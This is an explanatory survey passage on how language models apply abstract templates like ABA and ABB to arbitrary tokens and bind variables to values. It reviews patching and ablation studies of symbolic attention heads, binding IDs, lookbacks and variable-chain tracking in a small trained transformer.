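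The test problems used the same 80 predicates as the training problems, so this experiment measures how quickly a model can learn to use new tokens, not whether it generalises to them. The tenfold difference also has more than one possible cause, because Gemma already knows a lot about adjectives and letters, including how to output them, but has to learn about the unused tokens from scratch. To isolate the effect of collapse, one would have to replace the unused tokens' vectors with unrelated new ones before fine-tuning and see how much of the delay disappears. Lazić and colleagues say only that the slow training "may be an artifact of embedding collapse". They also acknowledge that their theory rests on additional assumptions and that most of their experiments use small models and a single type of problem.

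Developers who extend a model's vocabulary to another language already choose new starting vectors with care. *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual* (2024) compares several methods, including random vectors, and settles on one that splits each new token into shorter tokens the model already knows and averages their embeddings:

E(new token) = (1/*n*) × Σ E(shorter token)

Training converged better with this method than with the alternatives. The method gives related words related vectors, so it would suit a new Ukrainian word better than an abstract symbol, which has no pieces to average. For abstract symbols, results from the frozen logic models suggest that random vectors would work if they are distinct. Lazić and colleagues do not settle how best to fine-tune a model whose unused tokens have already collapsed.

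## How language models apply an abstract template to arbitrary tokens

A language model often has to apply a pattern to tokens that never filled it in training, even if the tokens themselves are familiar. For example, it may have to complete the sequence "bem zog bem", "tik lup tik", "ras fen" with "ras". Ordinary induction heads cannot do this by matching tokens, but large models usually complete such patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a circuit that would explain how.

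The prompts consist of random English tokens from the model's vocabulary, with a caret (^) between the items of a group and a line break between groups. In this format, the example is "bem^zog^bem", "tik^lup^tik" and "ras^fen^" on three lines. After two complete groups, Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each, supplied the right token 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary induction heads would, if anything, have made the right token less likely. A head that attends to earlier carets and copies whatever followed them would promote "zog", "bem", "lup", "tik" and "fen", but not the correct answer, "ras", which follows a line break.

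### The three stages

Every item in these prompts was a single token, and we assume the same of each nonsense word in the example. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head complete the pattern, one after another.

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, work at the last item of each complete group. At the second "bem", such a head compares the token there with the earlier ones and finds the first "bem". It then carries forward only the position of the match, "first" in the group, rather than the token "bem" itself, as an ordinary head would. If the group had been "bem zog zog", it would have carried "second". Yang and colleagues treat these two outputs as the variables A and B. In effect, the head has learned the operation that is built into relational cross-attention.

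Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the final caret, where the model has to make its prediction. They attend to the last item of each complete group, where the symbol abstraction heads stored their result, and copy that result to the final caret. The model now represents that the next item should be A, but not yet which word A stands for.

Retrieval heads, in the later layers, also work at the final caret. They compare a query containing A with the keys at "ras" and "fen". The key at "ras" matches, so the heads copy the token "ras" itself to the output.

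For this last step to work, the model must already have marked the position of "ras" as A. Yang and colleagues assume that it adds this mark to the residual stream, much like the "binding IDs" that other researchers have described. The mark cannot come from matching "ras" to an earlier copy, because "ras" has appeared only once. "Ras" resembles "bem" and "tik" only in coming first in its group.

### How to tell a variable from a token

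To find these heads, Yang and colleagues used activation patching with specially paired prompts. In the example, the pairs would look like this:

| Run | First group | Second group | Last group | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run | bem zog bem | tik lup tik | ras fen | ras |
| Donor with another variable | zog bem bem | lup tik tik | fen ras | ras |
| Donor with another token | bem zog bem | tik lup tik | fen ras | fen |

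The donor with another variable follows ABB, but its words are ordered so that its answer is still "ras". Patching its state into the receiving run should change nothing if the state carries the word "ras". If the state carries the variable, the receiving run should answer with B from its own last group, which is "fen". The donor with another token follows ABA, like the receiving run, but its last two words are swapped. Patching in its state should change the answer to "fen" if the state carries the word, and should change nothing if it carries the variable.

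The causal mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the expected new answer. If f(*y*) is the score, or logit, that the unpatched model gives to token *y* before softmax, and f\*(*y*) is the same after patching, then

score = [f\*(fen) − f\*(ras)] − [f(fen) − f(ras)]

The score can be positive even when the patch does not change the model's answer. Suppose the logits for "ras" and "fen" are 12 and 9 before the patch, and 11 and 10 after it. The score is −1 − (−3) = 2. The model still answers "ras", but the odds of "ras" over "fen" have dropped from about 20:1 to less than 3:1.

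Yang and colleagues patched one head at a time and averaged the scores over 200 prompts that the model had answered correctly. To find symbol abstraction heads, they used the donor with another variable and patched at the last item of each complete group. For the other two types, they patched at the final caret, using the same donor for symbolic induction heads and the other donor for retrieval heads. They then randomly swapped patched and unpatched values 5,000 times to see how high a score could arise by chance among the 5,120 heads. They kept only heads that scored higher.

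Relatively few heads passed, and they appeared in the predicted order, with symbol abstraction heads in early layers, symbolic induction heads in middle layers and retrieval heads in later ones. The strongest individual scores were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads and between 1 and 1.2 for the others. A score of 0.5 means the odds change by a factor of 1.6, and a score of 1.2 means they change by a factor of 3.3. The model probably needs several heads of each kind to act together.

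### What the heads attend to and carry

The heads' attention patterns largely matched the proposal. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA groups and to the second in ABB groups. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the last items of the complete groups, and retrieval heads to whichever of the two words in the last group was the answer. The patterns for symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were sharper in the second group than in the first.

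To find out what the heads represent, the researchers compared the heads' internal vectors across prompts in which the same token sometimes serves as A and sometimes as B. Vectors that represent the variable should be similar whenever the variable is the same, even if the token differs, while vectors that represent the token should be similar whenever the token is the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each ideal pattern, with the variable first and the token second.

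| Kind of head | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | separate test | separate test | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The values are the best evidence here. As proposed, they match the variable in the first two kinds of head and the token in retrieval heads. The outputs show the same pattern, but partly because of how the researchers chose the heads. A head counts as a symbol abstraction head only if replacing its output from an ABA prompt with its output from an ABB prompt changes the model's behaviour, so its outputs must differ between the two.

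The keys of symbol abstraction heads fit less well. These heads have to find a repeated token, but their keys match the variable pattern much better than the token pattern. The keys may still contain enough information about the token for the comparison, since a similarity measure mostly reflects whatever varies most in a vector and can miss smaller differences.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads represent a variable in the same way when different words fill it. They trained a linear classifier to identify the variable, A or B, from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts that shared no tokens with the training prompts. The classifier was right 98.6 per cent of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent for symbolic induction heads. The outputs of both also fitted the variable pattern slightly better when the model answered correctly than when it made a mistake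 (0.52 against 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads, and 0.63 against 0.49 for symbolic induction heads).

In the last test, an ablation, the researchers removed heads of one kind cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the probability of the right answer on 40 new prompts. For each of the three kinds, that probability soon fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to get the same drop. The model therefore needs the high-scoring heads for this task, though the researchers did not report how removing them affected other tasks.

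### Induction heads and function vectors

The model seems to use mostly different heads for symbolic induction and ordinary induction. Yang and colleagues gave every head the standard prefix-matching test to check whether symbolic induction heads were just ordinary induction heads following the "fuzzy" version of the induction rule that Olsson and colleagues suggested. The prefix-matching scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the symbolic induction scores.

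They found a much closer relation to function vectors, which Todd and colleagues described in 2024. A function vector is the combined average output of certain heads over many prompts for one task. Adding it to a run without useful examples makes the model perform the task. Researchers measure a head's contribution by shuffling the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the rule, replacing the head's output with its average from intact prompts, and checking how much of the right answer's probability returns. This measure correlated at 0.86 with the symbolic induction score. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2025, covers only one model and gives 0.13 and 0.82 instead of 0.11 and 0.86.

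Yang and colleagues conclude that these are essentially the same heads. The correlation is less surprising because both measures use ABA and ABB prompts, insert information about the rule at the final caret, and check whether the answer then follows the rule. It doesn't show that the heads behind function vectors for quite different tasks also work with variables.

When the researchers measured the function-vector effect at the last item of each complete group instead, it correlated with the symbol abstraction score (0.47) but not with the symbolic induction score (0.06). They suggest that symbol abstraction heads produce a function vector for each example, and symbolic induction heads then combine these vectors.

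### Other models and harder analogies

The researchers repeated the patching tests on 12 more open models, this time with ten complete groups in each prompt. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models did the task nearly perfectly and had significant heads of all three kinds, in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, though some of their heads passed the tests for the other two kinds.

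Yang and colleagues suggest that the circuit may only emerge when the model or its training data are large enough. The GPT-2 design is probably not the obstacle, because small models of this design developed symbol abstraction heads when trained only on such patterns (Li and Webb, 2026, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). However, those models applied the rule without symbolic induction or retrieval heads.

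Two further tasks test Llama-3.1 70B on relations other than sameness. In letter-string analogies, the prompt gives "[i j k] [i j l]" and "[b c d] [b c e]", and the model has to continue "[w x y]" with "[w x z]". It got 99.2 per cent right when the last letter moved forward in the alphabet and 82.0 per cent when the first letter moved back. In verbal analogies, it has to complete "lazy :" with a synonym or "energetic :" with an antonym. "Idle" is the answer to both, so the relation can again change while the answer stays the same. The model ranked the right word above the one the wrong relation would give in 77.0 per cent of synonym problems and 88.4 per cent of antonym problems, where chance is 50 per cent.

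Patching revealed the same sequence of early, middle and late heads in both tasks, but the individual heads sometimes differed. The table gives the correlations between heads' scores, first between the two rules within each task and then between the tasks.

| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Letters forward and back | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
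| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| ABA/ABB and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ABA/ABB and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

The verbal analogies fit the proposal least well. The heads that carry the rule for synonyms tend not to carry it for antonyms, and the "retrieval heads" are unrelated to those for ABA. The two sets of retrieval heads can hardly be doing the same job, because "idle" does not appear in the last line of the prompt, so no head can retrieve it from there. In letter strings, "z" is also missing, but the MLP layers had their main effect after the retrieval heads, so the model might retrieve "y" first and then turn it into "z". For verbal analogies, the shared names mean only that some early, middle and late heads pass the corresponding patching tests.

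### The same circuit with fewer examples

Yang and colleagues studied prompts that the models had already mastered. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, applied the same tests to Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B with zero to ten examples. Gemma completed 17 per cent of ABA prompts correctly with one example and 99 per cent with ten. ABB was easier at first, at 57 per cent with one example. Ordinary induction heads may partly explain this, since at the final caret they promote "fen", which is right for ABB and wrong for ABA.

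Gemma mostly used the same heads with ten examples as with one. Three of the top five symbol abstraction heads, four of the top five symbolic induction heads and three of the top five retrieval heads stayed in the top five, and their effects grew. For ABB, the score of the leading symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 to 7.4.

The growth was less uniform in other models. In Qwen, the leading symbolic induction head scored 2.20 with one example, 3.51 with two and 1.67 with ten, while other heads' scores rose. Some of the rise in scores would also be expected in any model that becomes more certain of its answers, because the score measures a change in logits, and a more certain model has a larger logit difference to change.

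Patching between prompts with different numbers of examples is a better test. Wessel took the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples and put them into prompts with one example or none. With no examples, the prompt is "ras^fen^", which has no complete groups where symbol abstraction heads could act, so she patched only the other two kinds of head. The table gives the percentage of 200 prompts that the model completed according to ABA.

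| Model and examples in the receiving prompt | Unpatched | Symbolic induction heads | Same, from a donor with other tokens | Retrieval heads | All stages | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, none | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2-2B, one | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, none | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, one | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
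| Qwen 3-4B, none | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B, one | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

In Gemma, patching all available stages raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent with no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent with one. Part of this gain is unrelated to the rule, because the donor's last group contains the same words as the receiving prompt and its retrieval heads therefore already carry the right answer. Wessel points out that patching retrieval heads alone raises accuracy much less than patching everything, so the answer word can't be the only cause. But the effect of patching them alone isn't negligible (fourth column).

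The clearest evidence comes from donors with entirely different tokens, because they do not contain the answer. With no examples, symbolic induction heads from these donors raised Gemma's accuracy from 1 to 23 per cent and Llama's from 2.5 to 38.5 per cent. In Qwen, they had almost no effect on ABA without examples, though they raised ABB from 2.5 to 26.5 per cent. For Gemma and Llama, where the intervention works on both rules, this is good causal evidence that the heads carry information about the rule that applies to other words.

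Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from the 29 significant heads in Gemma, and added it to the residual stream at layer 12 in prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1 to 86 per cent on ABA and from 11 to 89 per cent on ABB, whereas random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to almost zero. With the function vector added, ablating the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 13 per cent on ABA and 29 per cent on ABB. Ablating the symbolic induction heads reduced it to 65 per cent on ABA and made no difference on ABB. These results are consistent with the idea that the vector mostly substitutes for the symbolic induction heads and that the retrieval heads then use it.

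However, these results required multiplying the vector by 25. At its natural size, the vector raised accuracy on ABA to only 2 per cent, and at ten times that size it raised accuracy to 55 per cent. The experiment shows that a strong enough signal can make the later heads apply the rule. It is weaker evidence about how they work in an ordinary prompt, where the signal is never that strong.

Wessel concludes that examples amplify a circuit that exists before the model is given any. The heads must already exist, since a model's weights do not change while it processes a prompt, but Wessel found that mostly the same heads matter however many examples there are. She also replicated the pattern on letter strings in Gemma. The leading symbolic induction head and the leading retrieval head were the same as for ABA and ABB, but the symbol abstraction heads were different.

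Her replication is only partly independent, because she used Yang and colleagues' method and token list. She notes that comparing ABA with ABB can reveal only components that behave differently under the two rules. Any heads that both rules need, such as those that detect where a group begins, would be missing from the circuit.

### Variables or places?

Yang and colleagues call the circuit symbolic because a variable has the same representation whatever token fills it, and because it refers to content held elsewhere. They found that the first property holds only approximately, since the outputs of symbol abstraction heads also reflect which token is present. Wessel's patching experiments suggest that this matters in some models, because donors with other tokens worked less well than matched donors in Gemma and Qwen, though not in Llama. Yang and colleagues wrote in their February version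 that the model more likely approximates the proposed circuit than implements it precisely, but they leave the question open in the later version.

The second property leaves open the harder question of whether A and B are variables at all. A model could follow a simpler rule, copying the item two back for ABA and one back for ABB, and learn the distance from the examples. At the second "bem", one head would find the first "bem" and record that it lies two items back. At the final caret, another head would read "two back" from the earlier groups, and a third would copy "ras" from two items back. This account predicts the same attention patterns and patching results as an account with variables. It also explains the decoding results, because "two back" is the same for all words.

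In the templates ABA and ABB, the first item is always A and the second is always B, so the pattern in the keys and values at those positions could represent either the variable or the item's position in the group. Yang and colleagues propose that the values of symbol abstraction heads represent position within the group, and that the model then derives the variable from that position.

They tested the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads more closely, with the four-item templates AABA, ABCB and ABCC. An ordinary induction head finds the right position by the token that came before it, so a symbolic one might use the variable that came before. B comes before the fourth item in AABA but before the third in ABCB. If the keys encoded the preceding variable, the keys for those two items should be similar. If they encoded an item's place in the group, the keys for third items should be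 similar across templates, and so should those for fourth items. The correlations were stronger with place (0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys) than with the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29).

These heads therefore seem to look up "the third item of earlier groups" more than they continue a sequence of symbols. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because looking up a position lets the model handle more complex patterns than matching a single preceding variable would. However, it makes the name "induction" slightly misleading. Wessel describes the task as essentially "a 3-column table with a copy operation", which also fits the mechanism.

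A circuit that tracks places still does much more than associate particular words. It has to identify from the examples which place to copy, even when it has never seen the words together. A place in a group is also more abstract than a fixed position in the text, because the model has to identify where each group begins. The difference between place and role becomes important when an item's role no longer depends on its place.

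### Tests that would separate the accounts

Patching between templates of different shapes could help. Suppose the receiving prompt follows ABCA and ends with "ras fen dov", so the unpatched answer is "ras". One could patch in the symbolic induction heads' outputs from a prompt that follows AABB, and then from one that follows ABB. The expected answer depends on what those outputs represent:

| Donor template | The variable B | A place in the group | A distance |
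|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | fen | dov | dov |
| ABB | fen | fen | dov |

In AABB, the last item repeats the third, which is the item just before it. The third item is also the second new word, so its letter is B. The prediction in the first column assumes that the model labels variables in order of first appearance, as the template does. If the model labeled them differently, that column would be wrong, but the other two would still hold.

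Irregular spacing would be another useful control. Every complete group in these prompts is exactly six tokens long, and Wessel discarded prompts that were not the required length. Adding extra carets between some items would show whether the heads count tokens or items. A stricter test would mark roles with labels and put the word to repeat first in one group and second in the next, so that no rule about order could solve the task.

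Two other papers offer a way to classify the heads. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) distinguishes heads that attend to specific positions from heads that attend to specific symbols wherever they appear. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) constructs tasks that a one-layer transformer can solve with a purely positional or a purely symbolic head. Nobody appears to have run such tests on the heads of the three-stage circuit.

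There also seems to be no published critique of the circuit, and few groups have tried to reproduce it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, support one part of the proposal with a different method. They built sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" from two vocabularies that share no tokens. They then trained a classifier on one vocabulary to identify the template from what each layer adds to the residual stream, and tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers of their main model, Qwen3. In roughly the same layers, the identity of the visible token became harder to recover. But their templates also differ in which positions hold matching tokens, so the classifier could have relied on position. They also did not look for the three kinds of attention head.

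Park and colleagues found that when a language model follows random walks through a graph described only by the prompt, its token representations rearrange to mirror the graph, which suggested that the model was flexibly manipulating them. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the model's performance entirely to ordinary induction circuits, and reports that ablating their heads substantially reduces it. That explanation does not work for ABA, but the case is a reason for caution, because a striking internal pattern may have a simple cause.

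None of these experiments includes untrained tokens. One could put Gemma 3's unused tokens into the slots and see which stage of the circuit fails. Symbol abstraction heads only have to detect a repeated token, so they might still work if the unused tokens' vectors are distinct enough. But even if the retrieval heads then fetched the right vector, the model might fail to output the token.

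## How models bind variables to values

To run the program "a = 3, b = 7, print(a)", a model has to keep track of two pairs at once, a with 3 and b with 7, without mixing them up. The program "a = 7, b = 3, print(a)" contains the same variables and values but prints 7 instead of 3. If a network only added the vectors for a, b, 3 and 7, it would get the same sum for both programs.

In the ABA sequences, the model must infer from examples which word to repeat, and retrieval heads then fetch it. A program names the variable to look up, so the hard part is finding its value.

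### Tensor-product binding

Paul Smolensky proposed the classical solution for neural networks, tensor-product binding, in 1990. The network stores each pair as a table, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of the variable's vector times the *j*-th number of the value's vector. It then adds the tables together. Suppose that a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1), 3 is (1, 2) and 7 is (3, 1):

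```
a with 3     b with 7     sum
1 2          0 0          1 2
0 0          3 1          3 1
```

To look up a variable, the network multiplies the variable's vector by the sum. For a this gives (1, 2), the vector for 3, and for b it gives (3, 1), the vector for 7. If the program had assigned 7 to a and 3 to b, the two rows of the sum would be swapped.

The answer is exact only if the variables' vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If b were (0.6, 0.8), looking up a would return the vector for 3 plus 0.6 times the vector for 7, or (2.8, 2.6), which is closer to 7 than to 3. The table is also large, since vectors with 512 entries need a table with 262,144. But the method works for any value that has a vector, including one the network has never seen, because the network does not have to learn anything about particular values.

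A transformer has a separate residual stream at every position, so it does not need to fit all the variable-value pairs into one table. It can leave the values 3 and 7 at their original positions, as long as the residual stream shows which variable each belongs to.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models give both members of a pair the same tag, called a binding ID. In their main task, the model gets a short text in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and must answer where one of them lives. If the model gives "Alice" and "France" one tag and "Bob" and "Thailand" another, it can answer by finding the country whose tag matches the person's.

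They first tested whether the state at a country's position contains everything the model uses about that country. They ran LLaMA, with 30 billion parameters, on a second text about other people and countries. They then replaced the state at Alice's country in the first text with the state at the first country in the second text, and left all other states unchanged. The model then gave answers about Alice that matched the new country, and its answers about Bob did not change.

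To test whether the model was simply using the distance between words, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position signals so that the states for the two people moved past each other. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general bias towards countries that come later in the text.

They then tested a more specific hypothesis, that the model adds the tag as a vector:

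state at person *k* = vector for the person + person tag *k*

state at country *k* = vector for the country + country tag *k*

If this is right, averaging the states at each position over many texts and subtracting the first country's average from the second's leaves only the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" should swap the tags without affecting the countries. The table gives the percentage of answers that were still right according to the original text.

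| Tags swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries' | 0 | 3 |
| People's | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 97 | 100 |

The score only measures which of the two countries in the text the model rates as more likely, so a model that could no longer tell which country went with which person would score about 50 per cent. A score near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's country. Swapping both sets of tags makes the pairs match again, and the model answers correctly. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses the tags to match people with countries in these two-pair texts.

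Combinations of existing tags often work as tags themselves, though not every vector does. With a smaller LLaMA model, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with various mixtures of them. The model could answer when the two new tags were far apart, but its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when they were close together. Tags also transferred between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where chance is 33 per cent, accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own tags, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruit, and 71 per cent with tags from one about coloured shapes. It was only 47 per cent with tags from short biographies, where the attribute is several tokens long.

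Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and swapping the IDs worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task in which the model binds the two items directly, without binding IDs.

### Order of mention

A tag could record only whether a pair came first or second. Moving the states afterwards does not rule this out, because the model has already assigned the tags by then. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a small subspace of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which items appear. Editing the activations in that subspace changed which attribute the model assigned to which entity.

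In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues trace how a model uses this order. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. At the position of each drink, the model stores the order numbers of the character and the container. When it processes the question, it retrieves the order numbers of the character and container named there and uses them to find the drink's order number. It then uses that number to find the drink.

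Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. The model puts one copy of a piece of information next to the content it will need later, and another at the position that will need that content. An attention head then matches the two copies. An ordinary induction head needs only one such copy, because it matches the current token directly.

One of their experiments separates the two steps. Suppose the drinks in the receiving story are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The donor story has different drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, and its right answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the donor run into the receiving run of Llama 3-70B. Doing this in layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both stories. The copied state must have contained something like "the first drink",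 which the later layers then looked up in the receiving story. After layer 56, the answer was tea in all 80 test cases, so by then the state contained the drink itself.

With two characters, two containers and two drinks, the model only has to distinguish "first" from "second". To track 20 variables in a program, a model would need a much finer record of order.

### Order, content and pointers

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order is only one of three things models use. Suppose the receiving prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The donor prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers copy the state at the donor prompt's last token into the receiving prompt, just before the model retrieves the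 answer. The model's answer then depends on what the copied state contains.

| Copied information | Answer in the receiving prompt |
|---|---|
| Order: the second group | jam |
| Content: the group that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer: the place where "pie" stands | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

With 20 groups, order almost completely determined the answer if it indicated the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it determined only about 20 per cent of the answers in Gemma 2-2B. Many other answers came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model used order to locate the group only approximately. The researchers tested two models with every number of groups from 3 to 20, and order determined a smaller share of the answers in the middle as the list grew.

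Content and pointers make up for this, but which helps more depends on the answer's position in its group. A head can answer "What does Tim love?" by attending to the position that has "Tim" stored with it, which is the position of "tea". "Who loves tea?" is harder because "Tim" comes before "tea" and information in these models only moves forward, so nothing at "Tim" can record that he loves tea. But the position of "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it to "Tim".

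The first experiment cannot distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the word "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the donor's answer to "cod", which is not in the receiving prompt. If the copied state contained the word, the model should answer "cod". It did not do so when they copied the state from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. At the earlier layer, the state seems to have contained a pointer that had no target in the receiving prompt.

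The researchers also tested the account by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its group, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and to the token after that occurrence in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the answer came last, they stopped the word from attending to any of the listed items at any layer, and accuracy was still 90 per cent. Both results fit the account, because the model has to fetch a pointer from the list, whereas the question already contains the word needed for a search by content.

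To see how the three combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues predicted the model's scores for the groups with a simple formula:

score of group *i* = position weight × bell curve centred on the group that order indicates
+ content weight, if *i* is the group that content indicates
+ pointer weight, if *i* is the group that the pointer indicates

The bell curve is wider for groups in the middle of the list. The weights on content and the pointer depend on which group each one indicates, so with 20 groups there are 44 numbers to fit. On patched prompts not used for fitting, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A prediction based on exact order alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability, because it puts all the probability on one group, often the wrong one. Leaving out the pointer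 reduced the score from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, and leaving out content reduced it from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last.

The pattern was similar in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Patching makes the three kinds of information conflict, but in an ordinary prompt they all indicate the same group, so the pattern does not mean that these models get most questions about the middle of a list wrong. When the researchers made order match either content or the pointer, the model answered correctly almost every time.

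Each source of information can still fail. Order becomes imprecise in the middle of long lists, and content and pointers are useless if the item they refer to is missing from the prompt. When the researchers put filler sentences totalling up to 10,000 tokens between the groups, content had less influence, and order gave the model almost no information about groups in the first half, except the first group. They suggest this might explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

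The items in each prompt were all different, so these experiments do not show what happens when a program assigns a variable twice. After "a = 3, b = 7, a = 5", a search by content would find two values for a. The model would also need to use their order to choose the later one.

### Following a chain of assignments

These studies examine finished models. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch, so they could watch the ability develop. Their programs assign either a digit or another variable to each variable, and end by asking for the value of one. A short version might be:

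```
a = 3
b = 7
c = a
d = c
e = b
#d:
```

The answer is 3, which takes three hops to reach: d to c, c to a, and a to 3. The lines about b and e are distractors. The real programs have 16 assignments, chains of one to four hops, and distractors that may branch off the chain leading to the answer. Variables are lower-case letters and values are single digits, each one token. The researchers weighted the sampling towards long chains, including long distractor chains, because in early trials with simpler programs the model could find the answer by shortcuts such as picking the longest chain.

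The transformer has 12 layers with eight heads each and 37.8 million parameters, and its embeddings and unembeddings are separate. It trained on 450,000 programs and went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, it learned little more than that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, it reached 56 per cent, mainly by answering with the digit on the first line or, if there was one, on the second. By the third phase, which started at step 34,000, it had learned to follow the chains, and its final accuracy on new programs was over 99.9 per cent. Runs from five other random starting points went through the same phases.

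The shortcut in the second phase works well because the first line of each program always assigns a digit, as there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains tend to start near the top. The model answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when the correct digit was on the first line, and about 65 per cent of the time when it was on the second.

To find out how the final model follows a chain, Wu and colleagues used a donor program with a different digit at the start of the chain, such as "a = 5" in the example. They patched one position and layer at a time and checked whether the model now answered 5. Patching worked first at the digit itself, then in later layers at the right-hand sides further along the chain (the "a" in "c = a" and the "c" in "d = c"), then at the "d" in the last line, and finally at the colon. The digit thus moves from each line in the chain to the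 next.

Patching single heads showed which ones carry the digit. The researchers number each head by its layer, then by its place in that layer. Head 6.5 carries the digit over the first hop, with some help from 7.7. The second and third hops rely mainly on heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 bring the digit to the colon. Since 8.3 takes part in two hops, the model probably represents the digit in much the same way at each stage.

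Names and digits also seem to occupy separate parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues reduced its 512 dimensions to 256 components, then used classifiers to select ten that predict the digit and 26 that predict the variable's name. Swapping only the digit components between two programs changed the answer as expected in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87 per cent.

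### What remains of the early shortcuts

The final model still uses the first-line shortcut, but the second-line shortcut fades away. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has at least two hops, the digit moves to the colon in the first layer, without passing through the intermediate lines. For programs with the answer on the first line, patching at the colon after that layer succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time throughout training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the first-line shortcut, adds a general method, and overrides the shortcut when it would give the wrong answer.

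The shortcut is the part of the model that generalises worst across program lengths, although it looks the most reliable on ordinary test programs. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model remained accurate when the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

Wu and colleagues also report high accuracy on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer is not near the top. If the digit could move only one hop per layer, 12 layers would be too few, so the model may combine hops. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because a chain of 13 would leave only three distractors if these programs had the usual 16 assignments. Even for chains of four hops, patching traced the digit only as far as the second line of the chain, although the model almost always answered correctly. The digit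 may take several routes at once, in which case changing a single position would not change the answer.

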